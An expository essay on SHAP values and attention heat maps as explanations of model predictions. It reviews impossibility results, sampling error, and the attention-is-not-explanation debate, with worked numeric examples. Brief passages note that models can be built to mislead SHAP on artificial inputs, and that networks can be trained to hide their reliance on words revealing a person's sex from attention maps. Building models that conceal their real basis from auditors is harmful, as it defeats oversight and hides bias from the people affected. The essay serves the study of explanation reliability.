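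A feature can have a SHAP value of zero and still affect the prediction. If patients with both symptoms scored 0 instead of 2, each symptom would add 5 when it came first and subtract 5 when it came second, so both SHAP values would be zero. Yet removing either symptom would raise the score from 0 to 5. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite a cancer-trial study that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. That conclusion may be correct, but the values alone do not establish it.

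### Whether the model uses the feature

Suppose a model outputs the value of one feature, x1, and ignores a second feature, x2. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the SHAP values of the two features must sum to 0.5.

How SHAP divides a prediction among features depends on how the value function treats unknown features. Conditional SHAP averages the output over cases that match the known features. Interventional SHAP, also called marginal SHAP, keeps the known features fixed and fills in the others with values from the whole dataset, even if the resulting combination never occurs.

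| Known features | Average output, conditional | Average output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Conditional and interventional SHAP differ here only when x2 alone is known. Under conditional SHAP, learning that x2 is 1 reveals that x1 is also 1, so the expected output rises to 1. Each feature then adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to 0.25. Under interventional SHAP, x2 never changes the output, so x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0.

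Conditional SHAP thus gives x2 a non-zero value even though the model never uses it. This is consistent with Shapley's condition that a player who contributes nothing receives a value of zero, because x2 provides information about the output.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average but, according to Bilodeau and colleagues, used the interventional one in their experiments because it is easier to compute. The interventional version remains the most common in practice. Researchers still disagree about which version is right. Janzing and colleagues, and separately Merrick and Taly, showed that conditional SHAP can give large values to irrelevant features. Aas and colleagues instead looked for better ways to approximate Shapley values when features depend on each other. Sundararajan and Najmi compared several versions of the Shapley method and gave a case in which SHAP disagrees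 with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from the baseline to the input. They pointed out that it is unclear which one is correct.

The drawback of interventional SHAP is that it runs the model on impossible inputs, such as x1 = 0 with x2 = 1. A second model, with the output 11 × x1 − 10 × x2, agrees with the first on all real data, since it gives 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 0). Interventional SHAP gives its features 5.5 and −5. These numbers correctly describe the formula, but the large opposing effects never appear in a real case. Someone can also build a model that misleads SHAP by behaving differently on the artificial inputs the method creates.

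Conditional SHAP gives both models the same values, 0.25 and 0.25, because they behave identically on real data. It therefore can't show which feature a model's formula contains. Its values also depend on columns the model doesn't use. Without x2 in the dataset, x1 would get the full 0.5, and with a third identical column each would get about 0.17. A developer could make an embarrassing feature look less important by adding copies of it to the data.

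The conditional average is also hard to estimate. A dataset may contain hundreds of people with the applicant's income but nobody who matches her on ten features at once. A program therefore needs a second model to estimate how the unknown features vary with the known ones, and any errors in that model carry over into the explanation.

The choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the question. Interventional SHAP is better for an auditor who wants to know whether a lending formula uses ethnic origin directly, because it gives zero to any feature the formula does not use. A formula with a zero for ethnic origin may still treat ethnic groups differently, since it may use a postcode that is closely related to ethnic origin. Conditional SHAP can give ethnic origin a non-zero value in that case, but the value does not show whether the formula uses ethnic origin itself or only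 a proxy for it.

Switching versions does not solve every problem with correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) measured how often the ranking of two such features flipped under two settings of the shap software package. Under both settings, the ranking flipped about half the time when the features had equal effects and never when the effects were 1.5 and 0.5. When the effects differed by only 0.10, it flipped 47.9% of the time under one setting and 33.7% under the other. Neither setting computes exact conditional SHAP, so the experiment provides little evidence about that version, but the paper also gives a theorem that extends the problem to it when the two effects are equal.

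### Pixels with no connection to the network

*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) reports what looks like stronger evidence that SHAP credits features a model does not use. Its networks were trained to recognise handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Their weights could take only two or three values, including zero, so some pixels had zero weight to every hidden unit and could not affect the output. Kar and colleagues ran the shap package and counted a pixel as relevant if its absolute SHAP value exceeded a threshold δ. On average, 47% of the pixels counted as relevant had no connection to the hidden layer.

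The figure of 47% is the average of three runs with different sample sizes.

| Samples | Mean computing time | Relevant pixels with no connection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 s | 57.45% |
| 100,000 | 38.3 s | 46.34% |
| 1,000,000 | 173.6 s | 36.95% |

Exact interventional SHAP cannot produce this result. Revealing a disconnected pixel never changes the output, whatever the baseline and whichever other pixels are known, so the pixel's exact SHAP value is zero. Conditional SHAP could give such a pixel a nonzero value if its brightness helped to predict that of a connected neighbour. However, the most common implementation of SHAP is interventional, and a real conditional effect would not shrink just because the program drew more samples.

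Sampling error is a more likely cause. An estimator such as Kernel SHAP can give a non-zero value to a feature that has no effect if it samples only some of the feature sets. Suppose a model ignores feature C and outputs 1 if features A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. The exact values for an input with all three features are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the program samples only the sets {A}, {B} and {A, C}, the model outputs 0 for each. The values must add up to 1, and the best fit gives 0 to A, 0.5 to B and 0.5 to C. With 784 pixels, even a million samples cover a tiny fraction of the possible sets. Boetius and colleagues also warn that estimates can be inaccurate for highly non-linear models, and spiking networks, whose units either fire or stay silent, are an extreme case.

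The threshold δ then determined how many of these errors counted as relevant pixels, but Kar and colleagues do not give its value. A higher threshold would have excluded more of the errors, perhaps along with some pixels that do matter. They attribute the result to SHAP's black-box approach, which uses only inputs and outputs, but this cannot be the full explanation because exact interventional SHAP takes the same approach and gives these pixels zero. The evidence suggests sampling error combined with a low threshold, although they did not test this by varying the threshold or computing exact values. The result is still a serious warning for users, since most rely on estimates and have no list of disconnected inputs to check them against.

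### What would happen nearby

A refused applicant may read her SHAP values as advice about what to change. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, under which this can be no better than guessing, covers attributions with two properties:

- An attribution is complete if it has local accuracy, with the baseline average as its base value.
- It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the value that its own function would give it.

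Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that features vary continuously and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question, which a single training example can be enough to ensure. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough that, for any behaviour near the input, it includes a model that behaves that way there and is piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

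Suppose the applicant wants to know whether her score rises or falls with income near her current income. She may use any rule she likes to decide between the two, as long as it relies only on the attribution. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is her chance of being right if the score rises, and sensitivity is her chance of being right if it falls. Each is calculated for the model in the class where that chance is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, while always answering "rises" gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. No rule based on the attribution can guarantee her more than these guesses.

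Three models with income as their only feature show why. The applicant earns 40 thousand, and the baseline is one person who earns 60 thousand. By completeness, the SHAP value of income is the model's score at 40 thousand minus its score at 60 thousand.

| Model | Score at 35 | Score at 40 | Score at 45 | Score at 60 | SHAP value of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
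| B | 2.25 | 2 | 1.75 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | −2 |

An extra 5 thousand in income would raise her score under model A and lower it under model B, but the SHAP value is 1 in both. Models A and C are identical near her income but have different SHAP values. The proof generalises this construction by keeping the model fixed near the input and changing its slope further away until the baseline average produces any desired attribution. One therefore cannot infer how the model behaves near the input from the attribution alone.

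Models B and C are linear, so a user who knows the baseline can calculate their slopes from their SHAP values. For model C, dividing the SHAP value of −2 by the distance from the baseline, 40 − 60, gives the slope, 0.1. The same division for model A gives −0.05, the slope of model B, although A actually rises by 0.1 per thousand near 40. The method works only if the user already knows that the model is close to linear.

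Looking at a smaller neighbourhood does not help, because the SHAP value still depends on the distant baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient, which does not depend on the baseline, reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes.

One reply is that the theorem describes the worst case, and training may never produce the least favourable model in the class. The researchers accept that real training might give models enough structure to make attributions useful, but they offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is not confined to contrived models. The first is a calculation for the simple models ax^n − x, where a comes from a normal distribution and n is at least 2. For the input 1 and certain baselines, the attribution has a different sign from the slope in more than a quarter of the models.

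The second is a set of experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, including credit applications and the ages of shellfish, and three were collections of small images. The researchers trained ten networks on each dataset and took 20 test examples from each. They varied one feature at a time in 20 steps, by up to 10% of its range in either direction, to see whether raising it increased the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted both answers at close to chance level in almost all cases. Gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tables, but every method was close to chance on images.

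These experiments are strong evidence against a common reading of SHAP charts but weaker evidence that the values contain no useful information. The researchers predicted the direction of an effect by comparing the attribution with a threshold, and took a value above it to mean that increasing the feature would increase the output. That rule can fail even for a linear model. In the loan equation, the applicant with an income of 40 had a SHAP value of −0.5 for income because she earned less than average, although a higher income would have raised her score. A rule that took the baseline into account might have done better on nearly linear models. The theorem also applies to such rules, but it describes only their worst-case performance.

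The proof applies only to interventional SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but leave it to future work.

A more practical reply is to ask the model directly. A bank that wants to know whether an extra 5 thousand of income would change its decision can enter the new income and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and calculate how many runs some questions need. Suppose the output cannot change by more than L for each unit of a feature, and the user wants to tell a feature with no effect from one that changes the output by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. If she runs the model at n random points, she never reports an effect that does not exist, and her chance of finding a real one is

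1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, a chance of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. Using direct queries to answer a precise question about one feature therefore takes far fewer runs than using them for an open-ended search.

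### High values for irrelevant features

A feature can have the largest SHAP value even when it is irrelevant to the prediction in a strict logical sense. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, define relevance using minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set and irrelevant otherwise.

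One of their functions works like an alarm with three sensors and a switch. The alarm sounds if the switch is on and exactly two sensors fire. When the switch is on and all three sensors fire, the alarm stays silent. The three sensor readings guarantee silence whatever the switch setting, and they are the only minimal set of inputs that does, so the switch is irrelevant. Turning it off would change nothing, whereas changing any one sensor reading would set off the alarm.

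If all combinations of inputs are equally likely, each sensor has a SHAP value of about −0.12 and the switch has about 0.17. Learning that the switch is on doubles the chance of an alarm from 3/16 to 3/8 when nothing is known about the sensors, but changes nothing once all three are known. SHAP averages over both situations, so the irrelevant switch gets the largest value in absolute size.

Huang and Marques-Silva proved that functions with such problems exist for any number of features above two or three. The problems are therefore not limited to tiny examples, but the proof does not show how often they occur in networks trained on real data.

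SHAP's defenders can reply that attribution and relevance are different measures. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, and the switch affects that average. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this defence because the mismatch can be extreme. For a single classifier, SHAP can give zero to a feature that is crucial to the prediction and the largest value to one that plays no part in explaining or changing it. The paper adds that people have justified Shapley values with much stronger claims than this defence allows.

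The defence works for a reader who wants to know how the difference from the average is divided among the inputs, but not for an engineer who uses the ranking to decide which input to inspect or change. In the alarm example, the ranking would lead her to start with the switch.

Later work by the critics keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the usual value function and proposes one that depends on whether the known features are sufficient for the prediction. In the alarm example, a set of known features can have the value 1 if it guarantees silence and 0 otherwise. Whichever sensor becomes known last completes the guarantee, so each sensor gets 1/3 and the switch gets 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires in general that a feature's score be zero exactly when the feature is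 irrelevant. It also requires the scores to work for non-numeric classes, which ordinary SHAP cannot average.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that computing the new scores is at least as hard as computing exact SHAP values. The new scores measure a feature's share of a guarantee, so they do not show how far the feature moved the output above or below the average. For images, a guarantee can require many features. In the ten-digit networks that Kar and colleagues examined, the minimal sets averaged 280 to 437 of the 784 pixels, depending on network size.

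## What attention weights show and whether they explain a prediction

SHAP values depend on what replaces the inputs that are removed. Attention weights avoid this problem because the network computes them while making the prediction, with no change to the input. They record one step of the computation exactly. Researchers disagree about whether they explain the prediction, mainly because the network does so much other computation before and after that step.

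### How a head computes its weights

An attention head starts with one list of numbers for each position in the text. It multiplies each list by three sets of trained weights, which gives every position three shorter lists called a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine how much weight each position gets, and the values contain the information that the head passes on. To update one position, the head takes four steps:

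1. It multiplies the entries of that position's query by the matching entries of another position's key and adds up the products. It does this for every position it can draw on, which gives each one a raw score.
2. It divides the raw scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query. This stops the scores from growing just because the lists are long.
3. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each result and divides by the total. This operation, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights that are positive and add up to 1.
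4. It multiplies each position's value by its weight and adds up the results.

In symbols, with q, k and v for queries, keys and values, the weight that position i gives to position j and the head's output at i are

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

output_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

Suppose, for simplicity, that a head updating "drama" in the review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" can draw on only "suspense" and "unfulfilling". The query for "drama" is (2, 1, 0, 0). The key for "suspense" is (2, 0.4, 0, 1) and the key for "unfulfilling" is (−1, 2, 1, 0). The raw scores are 4.4 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2.2 and 0, and the exponentials are about 9 and 1. The weights are therefore 0.9 for "suspense" and 0.1 for "unfulfilling".

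An attention heat map shows a head's grid of weights as colours. Many charts shade the words of the text using only the row for one position, such as an extra token that feeds the classifier. A network with six layers and eight heads per layer produces 48 grids for one input, so whoever makes the chart has to choose a grid or average several. Averaging can hide differences between heads. If one head splits its weight 0.9 to 0.1 between two words and another splits it 0.1 to 0.9, the average is 0.5 for each word.

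### What the weights leave out

The weights omit the values. Suppose that, at full weight, the value for "suspense" would add 0 to the network's "negative" score and the value for "unfulfilling" would add 5. The actual contributions are

suspense: 0.9 × 0 = 0

unfulfilling: 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

The heat map shades "suspense" nine times as strongly as "unfulfilling", although only "unfulfilling" contributed to the result. If the value for "unfulfilling" had been −5 instead, its contribution would have been −0.5, but the heat map would have looked the same.

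Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, examined how often attention weights mislead because they lack a sign. They removed or masked the most heavily weighted part of each input and counted a violation if the network became more confident in its answer. In questions about photographs, for example, the most heavily weighted region had often lowered the network's confidence. They compared nine explanation methods on six kinds of task, and raw attention was among the worst. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which does have a sign, greatly reduced the violations. Raw attention was bound to do badly because its weights are never negative, but the test is still fair given how people use the charts, since readers usually take a bright region as a reason for the answer.

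Attention weights also refer to positions, and after the first layer the list of numbers at each position contains information from other words. A large weight on the position of "drama" in layer 5 may therefore pass on information that came from "unfulfilling" in layer 2.

Information can also bypass attention. A residual connection adds each layer's attention output to the list of numbers already at that position, so a position's own information can travel from layer to layer without appearing in any attention chart. The feed-forward network can then strengthen, cancel or reverse what the heads gathered.

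Some tokens, called attention sinks, collect large weights regardless of their meaning. They are usually the first few tokens of a text. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found one while measuring how attention falls with distance. In a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters, a token 95 positions back received about an eighth as much attention as one 5 positions back. At a distance of exactly 100, where their sampling landed on the first token of the text, the figure was 3.7 times as much. The usual explanation is that a head's weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is useful, so the head learns to put the surplus on a token whose value adds almost nothing. Like "suspense" in the example above, a sink then has a large weight but little effect on the output, yet in a heat map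 it looks like the most important word.

### Combining the layers

Attention rollout is an attempt to trace the weights back to the original words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads in each layer into one grid W and then account for the residual connection by calculating

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

where I is a grid that gives each position a weight of 1 on itself. Multiplying the grids of successive layers gives each original token's share in each final position.

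Take a text of two tokens, A and B. In layer 1, A draws 0.2 of its update from itself and 0.8 from B, while B draws 0.6 from A and 0.4 from itself. Averaging with I changes these to 0.6 and 0.4 for A, and 0.3 and 0.7 for B. In layer 2, A draws 0.8 from itself and 0.2 from B, which becomes 0.9 and 0.1. B's share in the final position of A is then

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.43

A chart of layer 2 alone would show a weight of 0.2 for B. Rollout gives B more than twice that weight because layer 1 had already mixed much of B into A.

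Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time, ranked the words by how far this moved the probability of the correct answer, and compared that ranking with the rankings from attention. They also tested attention flow, a variant that treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each word to the final layer. They used DistilBERT, a compact language model, to classify film reviews. The table gives average rank correlations for the final layer, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

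| Network and comparison | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb network, blanking out words | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb network, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

In the verb network, raw attention had a correlation of 0.69 in the first layer, where each position still held one word, but −0.11 by the third layer. This supports the view that mixing between positions causes much of the problem. However, the near-zero results for DistilBERT show that tracing the mixture does not always help.

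Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally everywhere, and it ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore presents its results as a description of how attention spreads information, and does not claim that they track the network's actual activations. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout also gives the same map whichever label the network predicts, so it cannot show why an image got one label and not another.

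In models that generate text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the first tokens have more chances to collect weight. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will favour these tokens without a correction. *AtMan* (2023) describes an attempt to adapt rollout to such a model for images and text. The maps had large artefacts at the last two patches of every image, and rollout scored far below the paper's own method.

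### The argument that attention is not explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, made the case against attention heat maps that later researchers have mostly argued about. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. A heat map explains a prediction faithfully only if the words with large weights were responsible for the prediction.
2. If they were, attention should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance.
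3. If they were, moving the weight to different words should also change the prediction. Otherwise a map that highlighted those other words would be an equally good explanation.
4. In recurrent networks, attention usually fails both of these tests.

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries information along. The networks in these experiments read in both directions, so the activations at each word could contain information from the whole text. A single attention step then combined these activations into one list of numbers for the classifier. For comparison, Jain and Wallace built simpler "averaging" networks, in which the activations at each word contained information only about that word until the attention step.

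They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Without ties, a τ of 0.08 means the rankings agree on 54% of pairs, and a τ of 0.84 means they agree on 92%. The table gives average results for five of their tasks. "Leaving words out" means deleting one word at a time and measuring the change in the output.

| Task | Recurrent, gradients | Recurrent, leaving words out | Averaging, gradients |
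|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey or baseball (baseball posts) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| IMDb film reviews (negative) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes (absent) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Across tasks, the average agreement (τ) between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 in recurrent networks and from 0.48 to 0.84 in averaging networks. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not the ground truth about importance, and the many unimportant words in a long text could add noise to τ. But noise should have reduced the agreement between gradients and the effects of leaving words out just as much, and those two measures agreed with each other considerably better on nearly every task.

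"Attention is not Explanation" tests the third premise by shuffling each input's attention weights 100 times and recording the median change in the output. Many predictions hardly moved, even when a single word had held most of the weight. The paper then uses optimisation to search for weights that differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was". The network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with either set of weights.

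Positive diagnoses of diabetes were an exception, since moving the attention weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in a patient's notes determine this diagnosis, so the network can't rely on other words instead.

Very different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose three words have the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give a weighted sum of 2, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) shows that such alternatives exist whenever a text has at least two more tokens than the head's value lists have entries. Naim and Asher defend attention by removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call what remains efficient attention. In the example, both sets of weights reduce to one third for each word. This answer is unique, but it gives weight to two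 words that had none in the second set. They also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative. However, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 in the same example become about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15, so the results cannot always be read as shares.

Naim and Asher argue that attention must help to explain a transformer's output, because without attention the network would perform no better than its feed-forward parts. This is a good reason to believe that the mechanism matters, but it does not show that the words with the largest weights are the ones that mattered to a prediction.

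### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the evidence on correlations convincing but raised two objections to the argument from alternative weights. First, Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each input, after training, while leaving the rest of the network alone. A trained network computes its weights from the text, and nobody had shown that any network would compute the alternative ones. Second, even if one did, a second explanation would not make the first one false.

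The second objection is partly valid because a network can have two sufficient reasons for one answer, as with the "dull, boring film" earlier. A map that highlights either word is then correct but incomplete. Jain and Wallace anticipated this and answered that a model should highlight both. The objection also fits their example poorly, because "was" is not a second reason for calling a film bad.

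Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first checked whether attention mattered at all, by training networks with equal attention weights for every word. On two news datasets, accuracy barely changed. Attention cannot explain much in a network that does not need it, so they dropped these datasets. On the diabetes dataset, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

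Next they retrained the same network eight times from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied little on short film reviews but a lot on hospital notes of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights found for those notes less remarkable.

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that looks at each word in isolation and gave it fixed attention weights from other sources. If the recurrent network's weights were arbitrary, they should not have helped it. For the fourth test, they trained complete networks, which the original experiment had not done, to match the recurrent network's predictions while keeping their attention weights as different as possible. The table shows how well the simple network did with weights from each source.

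| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained rival | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were better guides than equal weights on every dataset, and much better than the rivals' weights on three of the four. They clearly contain information about which words are useful for the task, but this does not establish that they are faithful. A list of generally informative words, drawn up without looking at the recurrent network, might also help the simple network, but it would not show how the recurrent network reached a particular prediction.

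Wiegreffe and Pinter dispute Jain and Wallace's claim, but their own results partly support it. On all four datasets, they could train networks that matched the original's accuracy with substantially different attention, although the differences were smaller than when a program altered each input's weights separately. They concluded that attention can still provide plausible explanations, but that anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction should be cautious.

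Pruthi and colleagues later trained networks to give little attention weight to certain words while still relying on them. A company could use this technique to hide a model's dependence on words that reveal a person's sex, because a heat map of the attention weights would not highlight those words.

### Removing positions at the attention step

Jain and Wallace asked whether attention identifies the important words of the original text. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weaker claim that it identifies the positions that matter most from the attention step onwards. They set chosen weights to zero and scaled up the others so that the total was still 1. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, removing the first changes the others to 0.6 and 0.4.

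Removing the position with the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, so the weights carry some information. But on four datasets of reviews and questions, between 84% and 90% of decisions stayed the same after either removal, even though this network typically divided its attention among ten or fewer sentences. This may be partly because several sentences of a review often point to the same rating.

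They therefore removed positions one by one, in order of attention, until the decision changed. They compared this with a gradient-based order, which first removed the positions whose attention weights, if increased, would most have strengthened the decision. If attention identified the positions behind a decision, no other order should have changed that decision much sooner. In all 16 networks whose positions contained information from neighbouring text, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In ten of these networks, the gradient order took fewer removals for more than half of the texts.

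The results depended strongly on how much the network had mixed information between positions before the attention layer. Decisions changed late in recurrent networks, sooner in networks that combined each word with only its near neighbours, and soonest in networks with no mixing. In the networks with no mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. These results agree with the difference between recurrent and averaging networks in Jain and Wallace's data, and with Abnar and Zuidema's results by layer. Attention is a fairly good guide to which words affect a prediction while each position still represents one word.

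Mohankumar and colleagues found that the activations at different words in recurrent networks closely resemble each other. This may be another reason why these networks fare so badly, since it makes little difference which position gets the weight when they all contain nearly the same information.

### The case for input attribution instead

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought the debate had overlooked the simpler question of why researchers used attention to explain predictions when other methods exist for that purpose. Most of the researchers involved wanted to know which input words mattered most for a prediction, and they wanted a faithful answer that a developer could use. Gradients, leaving words out and similar methods are designed to provide this. They follow the computation all the way from the words to the output, whereas attention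 weights describe one point along the way. Researchers even judged attention by how well it agreed with gradients, when they could have used the gradients themselves.

They argue that convenience is a poor reason to use attention, because a developer can obtain gradients with one line of code and one extra backward pass through the network. They also cite a study by Ding and colleagues in which gradient-based methods matched words between languages better than attention did, even in machine translation, where attention heat maps began.

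The argument shows that attention is not specially suited to explaining predictions, but not that any particular alternative explains them well. Bastings and Filippova endorse no particular method and accept that some are unreliable, as gradients often were in Basu and Chakraborty's tests.

### Tests on current language models

The studies in the 2019 debate mostly used recurrent networks with a single attention step. Attention may also matter less for classifying a single text than for tasks such as translation, where performance drops sharply if the weights are made equal. Today's language models have attention in every layer and depend on it for nearly all their use of context, so we cannot assume that shuffling their weights would be equally harmless.

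In a study published in July 2026, Dangal and Shakya changed the attention in such models and measured whether the models' behaviour changed too. They tested the idea that function tokens, meaning articles, prepositions and punctuation, act as relays that keep earlier context available. If so, more attention to them should help a model use that context. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the raw attention score of every function token, in every head and layer, before the softmax. Adding 2 multiplies the exponential of a token's score by about 7.4, but its final weight rises by less because the weights must add up to 1.

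As intended, the change raised the average weight on function tokens at a distance of five tokens, from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B (a relative increase of 16%) and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B (24%). The table shows how the models' performance changed over longer distances.

| Model | Repeated runs | Effect of more attention to function tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
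| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 worse at longer ones |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does without controlling it, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They looked for improved predictions, but predictions can change without improving. The significant changes in OPT, for better and for worse, suggest that its attention affects its behaviour. The results count against the relay idea and the assumption that a token that gets more attention will be more useful. Dangal and Shakya did not check the weights at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where many of the null results lie, and their largest model had only about three billion parameters.

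Adding commas at likely clause boundaries worked better than adding attention. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of the correct word by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for the same number of random tokens. Dangal and Shakya suggest that a new comma gives the network an extra position for computation, while extra attention only draws more on positions whose contents are already fixed. But the random tokens were also inserted at random places, so placement may explain part of the difference between them and the commas.

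They also argue that the rate at which attention falls with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts, but in their main comparison the model whose attention fell less retrieved facts better. At 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 82% in OPT-1.3B, which ranked the correct name above three wrong ones in 84.0% of trials. Attention had fallen by 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, which did so in 58.5%. Their argument is better supported by the fact that both models improved at the task as the distance grew and attention fell, although the spacing between the facts changed at the same time.

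*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) examines an error models make about users' beliefs. If a user writes that she believes a false claim and asks whether she believes it, the correct answer is yes, but many models answer no because the claim is false. In all ten models tested, attention from the end of the prompt to the false claim was higher when the model went on to answer wrongly. The difference was statistically significant in nine, even after allowing for the length of the claim.

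A heat map would suggest that attention to the claim causes the error. To test this, Nguyen and Salim subtracted a constant from the raw attention scores of the claim's tokens while the model produced its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 73.9% to 82.4%. Its accuracy at judging whether the claims were true fell by only about one point, so a general shift towards answering yes doesn't explain the gain. In Qwen 3.5 9B, accuracy rose by one point, which could be chance, and the effects in the other eight models were smaller, mixed or absent. Nine models showed the same attention pattern, but changing it clearly improved accuracy only in Llama.

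Attention may also fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a model that had been told not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model's tendency to use the word was strongest, the average share of attention on the word's mention in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. Averaging over all heads could hide a difference in one or two of them, but comparing the averaged maps would not have explained the failures.

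### Using attention to study what a head does

Bastings and Filippova stress that their criticism does not apply to research on the role of attention itself. Such research might claim that a head connects pronouns with the people they refer to, which is a claim about one component over many inputs. The head's weights are direct evidence of where it draws information from, so they are a sensible place to look for this pattern, though they do not show what the head passes on or whether later layers use it. By contrast, the claim that a model classified a review as negative because of a particular word is about one output, and it requires evidence that the output depended on that word.

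Abnar and Zuidema show how such a hypothesis might begin. They hid the pronoun in "The author talked to Sara about [his or her] book" and compared the language model BERT's choice of pronoun with its attention to "author" and "Sara". Rollout and flow both gave a higher score to the person who matched BERT's choice. In a second sentence, about Mary and John, only flow did. Random guessing between two candidates would be right half the time, so two sentences are far too few to support the hypothesis. Testing whether a particular head resolves pronouns would require collecting many sentences, altering that head's weights or output, and checking whether the pronoun changes while other predictions stay the same.

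Grimsley and colleagues object that changing attention in a deep network while holding everything else constant is impossible, because all later activations change with it. This limits how precisely an intervention can locate a cause, but a changed prediction would still show that the output depended on what the attention head did.

Without such a test, a striking pattern may belong to a head that hardly matters. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) identified heads with a few distinct functions and found that most of the others could be removed. A head's heat map doesn't show whether the network needs that head.

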